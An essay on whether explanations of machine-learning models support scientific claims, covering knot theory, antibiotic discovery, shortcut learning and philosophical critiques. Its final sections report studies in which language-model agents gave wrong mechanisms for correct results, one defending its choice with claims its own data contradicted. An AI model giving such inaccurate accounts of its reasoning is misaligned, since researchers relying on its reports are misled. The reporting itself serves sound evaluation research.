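Davis divides the knot project into 11 steps, from choosing the invariants to proving the theorem, and credits machine learning with two of them, showing that the signature was predictable and reducing the inputs to three. The mathematicians invented the slope, thought of the exceptional knots and found the proof. The software that computed the invariants was probably more sophisticated than the network. Davis also argues that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough, because the relation was fairly simple and there were almost three million examples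 and only 12 inputs, three of which mattered.

Davis is probably right that the problem did not need a neural network, but the simplest statistics might have found only part of the answer. A knot's mirror image has the same λ and b, but the signs of its signature and a are reversed. In a collection that contains each knot and its mirror image equally often, λ and b therefore have no correlation with the signature, and a table of correlations would reveal only a. A method that can combine inputs, such as a random forest or the support vector machine that Davis suggests, could probably have found all three.

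Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding intuition". Understanding a theorem intuitively means that it makes sense to you without step-by-step reasoning, and knowing that certain features predict the answer 78 percent of the time does not give you that understanding. He adds that everyone involved had an incentive to emphasise the AI, because it was the reason for the worldwide publicity. He accepts the paper's account of what happened and does not dispute the mathematics.

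Davies, Juhász and colleagues write that machine learning let them observe an unexpected relationship between the signature and a, which led them to define the slope. This fits Davis's description but doesn't support his low estimate of machine learning's value here, because noticing where to look can be the hard part of a discovery. Geordie Williamson, one of the mathematicians on the *Nature* paper, later wrote in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) that it "remains hard" to use deep learning in his research, and that gradient attribution is apparently very brittle in real applications.

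Williamson had worked on the paper's other result, about the symmetries of permutations. Davis thinks the network contributed much more to that result than to the knot theorem. The network's inputs were graphs with up to 362,880 nodes, too large to study by eye. Attribution showed that a certain type of edge was unusually common in the parts of the graphs that mattered most, although the network had not received the edge types. This unexpected finding led the mathematicians to a theorem and to a stronger conjecture, which they checked by computer on about three million cases without finding an exception. That is good evidence, but the first knot conjecture had also fitted large datasets before someone looked for exceptions in the right place.

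### Searching a molecule for the part that matters

Whether a compound kills bacteria has to be tested in the laboratory, so the antibiotic study could not end in a proof. Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2023 as "Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning". *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) summarises how they narrowed down the candidates.

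| Stage | Number of compounds |
|---|---|
| Tested in the laboratory to train the models | 39,312 |
| Scored by the models | 12,076,365 |
| Left after filtering | 3,646 |
| Searched for an explanation | 380 |
| Chosen for detailed study | 2 |

The first laboratory tests measured whether each compound stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and whether it killed three types of human cell. The researchers trained graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict both properties. They kept compounds with high predicted activity against the bacteria, low predicted toxicity, a new structure, and chemistry suitable for a drug.

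To explain a high score, they looked for the part of the molecule responsible for it, which they call the rationale. A search program repeatedly removes atoms and bonds, and the model scores what is left. Suppose a molecule scores 0.90. It scores 0.88 after a side chain is removed, and 0.85 after one of its rings is removed too. If removing anything more lowers the score to 0.10, the remaining piece is the rationale. A molecule has too many possible pieces to try them all, so the program concentrates on promising removals, using a search similar to the one in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

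Such an explanation is partly faithful by construction, because the model gives the piece a high score even without the rest of the molecule. But the search could stop there and miss another piece that also scores highly. The small pieces may also be unlike the molecules in the training data, so the model's scores for them may be less reliable, as with the DNA sequences full of unknown letters.

Wong and Collins report that laboratory tests on the 380 compounds showed a substantially higher rate of true discoveries. They then focused on one rationale shared by two compounds. Both compounds worked against multidrug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, a drug-resistant form of *S. aureus*. The compounds appear to work by disrupting the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which the researchers say also prevents resistance. The first compound reduced MRSA in two mouse models,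 one of them a difficult-to-treat thigh infection.

### Did the mice confirm the explanation?

The mouse experiments confirmed the model's prediction that compound 1 would be a good antibiotic. The result would have been the same if nobody had computed a rationale, or if the search had highlighted the wrong half of the molecule. Lynn Silver, a consultant on antibiotic discovery whose opinion accompanies the summary, also praises the system mainly for its predictions, saying it may well improve the odds of finding new classes compared with random screening.

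The rationale shared by the two compounds is somewhat better evidence, since both compounds worked. However, two molecules that share one large piece often resemble each other elsewhere too, so some other common feature could be responsible. Wong and Collins also state more generally that the rationales represent structural features associated with antibiotic activity. That association could arise even if the rationales added nothing, because the search started from compounds that already had high scores.

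A fair comparison would match compounds by score. For example, it could test 50 compounds that contain the rationale and 50 that do not, all with a predicted activity of 0.8. If 20 in each group kill the bacteria, the predictions are useful but the rationale adds no information beyond the score. If 20 in the first group do but only 5 in the second, the rationale does add information.

A chemist could also edit the molecule, as the researchers edited the horse photographs, making some variants that change only the rationale and others that change only the rest of the molecule. Scoring each variant with the model and also testing it on bacteria distinguishes a bad explanation from a bad model. The table shows how to interpret the results for a variant that lacks the rationale.

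| | Variant does not kill bacteria | Variant kills bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives it a low score | The rationale matters to both the model and the bacteria | The model relies on the rationale, but the bacteria do not depend on it |
| Model gives it a high score | The bacteria depend on the rationale, but the model does not need it | The rationale is not necessary for either |

One variant would not be enough, because changing a molecule in one place can alter its overall shape or how easily it enters a cell.

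The closest equivalent to retraining the knot network would be to ignore the model and choose new compounds only because they contain the rationale. If many more of them kill *S. aureus* than comparable compounds without it, the structural class is real, regardless of how the model made its predictions. This matters more for drug development than faithfulness does, because a chemist wants to know which related molecules to make next.

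### What a proof covers and what an experiment covers

The theorem applies to every hyperbolic knot, including kinds the network was never given, whereas the mouse result applies only to one compound against MRSA under the conditions of the experiment. Wong and Collins note that activity still needs testing in other settings, such as in the presence of blood proteins. Around 90 percent of candidate molecules in traditional drug development fail before human trials or during phase 1, according to Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026) in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*.

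A proof requires an exact statement, and a list of three important invariants isn't one. The mathematicians first had to find the slope, and then a bound that held even for the twisted knots. By contrast, the antibiotic researchers could test compound 1 in mice without knowing why it worked, and their models used no information about how drugs attack cells.

Neither check tested the network. The proof would be equally valid if the gradients had highlighted λ, a and b by accident, and it does not show that the network computed anything like the slope. It is plausible that the network did, because it and the straight-line model were both 78 percent accurate, but comparing their errors knot by knot would be a more direct test.

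The knot study had the advantage, rare in biology, of using exact calculations on examples the researchers could generate freely. The model's predictions therefore could not depend on differences between scanners, stains or hospitals. When the researchers suspected an exception, they could generate thousands of knots of that kind.

### The attempts that nobody hears about

Both studies are well known because they succeeded. Only about 3 percent of the genetics papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed included laboratory tests, and researchers are more likely to publish such a test when it works. Two successes therefore show that an explanation can lead to a discovery, but not how often it does. Davis makes the same point about the permutation result, asking how many ways of presenting the graphs to the network the mathematicians tried and how many helped. For the antibiotics, the equivalent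 figure would be the number of rationales the researchers followed up before settling on one.

Broader searches among knots suggest that the slope was an unusual find. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) calls the theorem perhaps the most impressive result so far in this area, then describes a systematic attempt to predict numerical invariants from a polynomial or from up to three other numerical invariants. The most interesting relations it found linked one invariant to another, so relations that need several at once, as the slope does, seem to be either uncommon or hard to detect. *On the Learnability of Knot Invariants* (2025) reports that networks predicted some invariants much better than others, and that the Arf invariant, which is always 0 or 1, was especially hard to predict.

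A network's failure to learn a pattern does not prove that no pattern exists. Williamson gives the example of deciding whether a string of ten 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The rule is simple, but a standard network trained on only a tenth of the 1,024 possible strings does not reliably learn it. In another example, a network learned within seconds to find the places in a shuffled list of 35 numbers where the next number is smaller, but it almost never got a complete answer right when asked to do the same for the inverse of the shuffle. The two tasks became equally easy when each shuffle was written as a grid of 0s and 1s instead of a list.

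## From an accurate, explained model to a claim about the world

Most explanations of models, unlike those in the knot and antibiotic studies, never lead to a proof or an experiment. The scientist has only a model that predicts well and a correct explanation of that model. Oh and Jin argue that these cannot justify a claim about how the phenomenon works, and that improving either would not help.

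### What reliability and faithfulness compare

A model, h, predicts the outcomes of a phenomenon, f, and an explanation, g, describes the model. Researchers measure the model's reliability by comparing its outputs with the outcomes of f, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing g with h.

The scientist wants to know the structure of f, by which Oh and Jin mean its causes, its mechanism and what would happen under other conditions. Neither comparison uses that structure. High reliability is a reason to believe the model's predictions, but it gives no reason to believe that the phenomenon works the way the model does, even if the explanation of the model is perfectly faithful.

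*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) uses the history of scurvy to show why this matters. From 1797, the British navy gave all its sailors a daily ration of lemons because a trial had shown that lemons cured the disease. The remedy then failed unpredictably for more than a century. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper had weakened it, and the navy had replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody could explain the failures until chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s.

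### A marker, a posture and a perfect model

The first of Oh and Jin's three cases is a shortcut that new data can expose. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using positive and negative images from different sources. Saliency maps highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, along with the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. The networks did rely on the markers, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps had highlighted the markers in the same way as real signs of disease in the lungs, so telling them apart required knowledge of radiology and of the images' sources.

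In the second case, the shortcut works in every population that researchers can test. Suppose sick patients always lie on the X-ray table in one posture and healthy patients in another. As with the two genes that are always equally active, more data of the same kind cannot show whether a model should use the posture or the signs of disease. To find out, researchers would need a sick patient lying in the posture of the healthy ones, and there are none in the populations they can test.

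Researchers would have to create the exception, for instance by editing signs of disease into an image without changing the posture, or look for a ward that positions all its patients in the same way. Once they suspect posture, they can detect the shortcut by testing the model on such a ward. The example therefore shows that data collected without that suspicion may never expose the shortcut, but not that no data could.

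In the third case, the model uses no shortcut, because it agrees with the phenomenon on every input. Suppose an amount x of a nutrient raises a plant hormone to 2x, and growth is three times the hormone level, or 6x. Two models predict growth from x perfectly.

| | Route from nutrient to growth | Growth at x = 5 | Growth after disabling one intermediate step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Hormone = 2x, growth = 3 × hormone | 30 | 0 |
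| Model A | Unit = 2x, output = 3 × unit | 30 | 0 |
| Model B | Units x and 2x, output = 2 × their sum | 30 | 20 or 10 |

A faithful explanation of model B describes two parallel routes. A biologist who assumed that the plant has them too would wrongly expect some growth to continue after the hormone is blocked. A biologist who relied on model A would be right, but only by luck, since both models score perfectly on reliability and faithfulness. Oh and Jin conclude that even this correct belief is not knowledge.

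### Building the mechanism into the model

One reply is to allow only models with the right structure. If the biologist already knows that a single hormone carries the whole effect, a rule against parallel routes excludes model B. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation would then describe the plant correctly at that level of detail. But the biologist assumed the single route, so it is not a finding from the model. The rule also does not specify how the plant carries out each step.

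*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) is more favorable to such rules. It argues that ordinary deep networks do not meet the conditions for representing a phenomenon scientifically, but that theory-based limits on their design can make up for this. The two positions are compatible because theory is a form of outside knowledge.

Even the correct rule doesn't determine the hormone level in the plant. Data on nutrient and growth fix only the overall factor of 6, so the hormone could equally be 3x and growth twice the hormone. In *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, McCormick (2026) proves more generally that hidden quantities can be rescaled or transformed without changing the observed data, no matter how many observations researchers collect. Measuring the hormone itself would solve the problem here.

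### Strong and weak readings

Oh and Jin distinguish two claims a scientist might make from an explained model. The strong claim is that the phenomenon works as the explanation describes. The weak claim is that it might work that way, which makes the explanation a candidate hypothesis. Their argument rules out the strong claim unless other evidence supports it.

They take this distinction from *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022), which illustrates it with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 percent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. The model shows that mild individual preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism, but not that they did so in any real city. Many years passed before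 researchers found limited evidence that they had.

Oh and Jin add that even the weak reading needs outside support. A faithful explanation of the X-ray networks lists the side markers alongside the lungs but doesn't show which of them is worth investigating. To count as a hypothesis about disease, a feature must fit existing theory, agree with evidence from better-understood systems, or at least be open to an experimental test. Even the idea that side markers cause COVID-19 is testable, so in practice researchers rely on theory to decide which tests are worth running.

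The weak reading can still amount to a kind of understanding. Philosophers use the term "objectual understanding" for a grasp of how the parts of a subject are connected, even if the connections are only statistical. Boge and Mosig discuss the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists have learned a great deal from it about which shapes proteins have, but not why proteins fold into them.

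### Evidence that links a model to its target

Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, limits understanding, and that the model's complexity does not. Sullivan supports this by comparing three neural networks that are equally hard to inspect.

- A network that recognises melanoma from photographs of skin has a strong link, because doctors already know that the look of a mole is related to cancer.
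- Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records, has a weaker one. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors screen for diabetes routinely. This suggests that it relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.
- A network that guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs has almost none. Shown one gay and one straight person, it picked correctly 91 percent of the time for men and 83 percent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles.

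Sullivan therefore agrees with Oh and Jin that the decisive evidence comes from outside the model. But the melanoma example is weaker than it looks, because this network may not use the visible differences between melanomas and harmless moles. Another classifier identified horses by a copyright tag, even though horses have a distinctive shape. Sullivan suggests using saliency maps to detect such proxies, but some of those maps hardly change when the network's weights are replaced with random ones.

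Other philosophers doubt that a strong link is enough. Boge and Mosig point out that AlphaFold2 is closely linked to a large amount of good data about proteins but does not explain how proteins fold. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, attributes the problem to "mechanism uncertainty". On this view, a successful network has found a real dependency in the data, but the causal process that produces it remains unknown. Likewise, if a larger study of the blood test for Alzheimer's confirmed that fragment length predicts the disease, the link would be strong, but researchers would still not know why the fragments are shorter.

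### Can success in prediction be enough?

Durán (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, argues that scientists can be justified in believing a model's output without seeing inside the model, provided that the model is reliable. Accuracy alone does not make a model reliable. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions accurately even though it wrongly placed the Earth at the centre. Durán also discusses a network that classified 1,850 identity photographs as "criminal" or "non-criminal" with an AUROC of 0.954. When its developers shuffled the labels and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that the original result was not mere memorisation, but that result still gives no reason to believe that faces reveal criminality.

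Durán therefore judges reliability by three kinds of indicator: how well people built and maintain the algorithm, how it fits into scientific theory and practice, and whether it has survived debate among scientists. Durán (2025) extends this account to other algorithms used in science. Oh and Jin accept this kind of justification for predictions but not for claims about mechanisms. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Oh and Jin define reliability by outcomes alone, while Durán's definition already includes some of the outside knowledge that Oh and Jin ask for.

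Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) raise a more direct challenge in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*. According to the "no miracles" argument, the best explanation for the predictive success of scientific theories is that they are approximately true. Rowbottom and colleagues argue that a version of it applies to systems such as AlphaFold2, which may predict so well because they accurately represent important aspects of what they model.

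Predictive success can be evidence that a model has the right structure without guaranteeing it. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate models have the right structure, and that a test at new hospitals eliminates 2 of those and 64 of the other 80. The right models then make up 18 of the 34 survivors, or 53 percent, compared with 20 percent before. Oh and Jin show that this share need not reach 100 percent, but they don't show that it cannot rise. The calculation does need an outside estimate of how often wrong models fail at new hospitals. If the wrong models relied on a posture that accompanied disease at every hospital, none of them would fail and the share would barely change.

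### Explanations as tools for exploration

Oh, a co-author of the critique, had defended these methods two years earlier. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations can produce scientific understanding if researchers state the explanations' limits and test the hypotheses drawn from them. The main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. The best model relied on nerve structures and two less-studied cell types instead of the beta cells usually blamed for the disease. The researchers also measured the tissue directly and found that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass.

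Oh calls such findings genuine contributions to understanding how diabetes develops. The distance to fat cells, for example, is a finding that no longer depends on the model, but it is an association. Testing the proposed mechanism, that chemical signals from the fat cells affect neighbouring cells, would require an experiment. The defence and the later critique differ mainly in emphasis, since both require tests on the phenomenon itself.

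*Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2025) proposes that researchers train a model that predicts, say, heatwaves better than existing methods, find out which weather data it relies on, and compare these with what meteorologists consider important. A mismatch could lead to a discovery. The proposal requires explanations to be accurate, reproducible and understandable, but it depends mainly on the assumption that the model is causal. The explanation that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag met all three requirements and differed greatly from the experts' view, yet researchers could learn nothing about horses from it.

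Boge and Mosig make testability the main requirement. They also describe a method that doesn't require explaining the model's inner workings. When particle physicists removed the information about certain physical quantities from their data, a network that had distinguished signals from background noise stopped working. Explicitly adding those quantities to its training data had hardly helped. The network had evidently been extracting them already, though the tests did not show how.

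Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, prefer having experts certify a model's predictions to explaining an opaque model afterwards. They mainly criticize explanations meant to win users' trust, and accept that the same tools can help with debugging. Certified predictions may be enough for a hospital, but they don't help a scientist who wants to understand a mechanism.

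### Ordinary regression and experiments

Oh and Jin's argument does not require h to be a neural network. A biologist could fit a straight line to the plant data and get growth = 6x. The formula is the whole model, so the explanation is automatically faithful, but it gives no information about the hormone. McCormick likewise describes these limits as classical, and Boge and Mosig note that interpreting any scientific model requires background knowledge.

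Complex models do make matters worse. They are harder to explain faithfully, and with thousands of measured variables, the data cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Many mechanisms can make the same predictions for those combinations but different predictions for the rest. McCormick adds that large language models tend to reduce a set of possible mechanisms to one fluent explanation.

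The problem is also much older than machine learning. In the nineteenth century, many doctors blamed disease on bad air. Foul smells and stagnant water did predict outbreaks, and sanitation often improved health, but these facts also fit germ theory. More observations of the same kind could not show which theory was right. Germ theory became convincing once new evidence separated the smells from exposure to microbes.

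Experiments can narrow the gap in the same way. McCormick considers a question answered if every mechanism that fits the data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. If the biologist assigned the nutrient at random, both plant models correctly predict that one more unit adds 6 to growth. Their predictions differ only when the hormone is blocked. Suppose the biologist then runs the blocking experiment and adds a second input, z, which is 1 when the hormone is blocked and 0 otherwise. Growth is now 6x(1 − z), and a version of model B that keeps one route open predicts 10 or 20 where actual growth is 0, so it would fail an ordinary test of predictions.

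Oh and Jin therefore go too far when they say that agreement in behaviour determines nothing about structure. They count causal and counterfactual relations as part of structure, and a model that correctly predicts the results of experiments has some of those relations right. They could reply that the biologist had to know which experiment to run and that the blocker affects only the hormone. This is true, but laboratories often have such knowledge. Their argument still holds for purely observational data and for inner steps that no experiment has tested.

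### Right answers with the wrong physics

*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) shows how a check on outcomes can miss a wrong mechanism. Eulig gave language-model agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and asked them to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. A muon travels in a straight line and sends light toward the detector from a short stretch of its path, which produces a sharp early burst. An electron produces a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds.

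A good measure is the share of photons that arrive within 1 nanosecond of the first. Three of the five agents that received no hints computed a slightly different measure, the share that arrive in the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's own time range.

| Share of photons | Distance to detector | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first part of the event's own time range | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
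| In the first part of the event's own time range | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Within 1 nanosecond of the first photon | 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |

At 10 metres the agents' measure separates the particles well, and it would pass a test on new events at that distance. The agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper early burst, but the opposite is true. The measure reflected the number of photons. Electron events contain about eight times as many photons, so they are more likely to include a few very late ones. If most photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds and one arrives at 60, the first quarter of the range lasts 15 nanoseconds and includes nearly all of them.

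Across all conditions, Eulig found that agents reached a correct result but gave a wrong mechanism in four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. One agent rejected a false hint because its data contradicted the hint, then defended its choice of measure with claims that the same data contradicted. All five Claude agents that received the right formula applied it correctly.

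The numbers are too small to estimate how often this happens, one person classified all the runs, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The study also differs from the situation Oh and Jin describe, because its agents proposed mechanisms for the physics instead of explaining a trained model.

Eulig proposes a simple check, which is to derive a prediction from the stated mechanism and test it under conditions that the agent did not use to support the mechanism. This exposed four of the seven errors. Exposing the other three, shown in the table, required computing the 1-nanosecond measure on the same events. Eulig could do this only because the right measure was already known, which it would not be in a real discovery. Passing the check also does not confirm a mechanism, since a wrong one may predict correctly under every condition tested.

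Later benchmarks found similar errors. *EurekaBench* (2026) reports that agents predict well but, on many problems, propose mechanisms that violate basic common-sense assumptions. In a simulated physics world described in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026), an agent reproduced every held-out trajectory to within the noise but named the wrong force law. It had experimented only under mild conditions, where that law and the true one give nearly the same results.

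*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) scored prediction and mechanism separately in simulated worlds with altered laws of physics. In one world, air resistance grew with speed to the power 1.6. All five runs predicted the motion well enough to pass, but only one recovered the law, and at least one of the others settled on resistance proportional to speed. With suitable units, those two laws differ by less than 7 percent at speeds between 0.9 and 1.1, but at a speed of 4 the true law gives a force of 9.2 and the proportional law gives 4. With altered gravity, four of five runs found roughly the right exponent, but only one run predicted the motion accurately enough to pass, so a test of predictions alone would have rejected at least three of those four.
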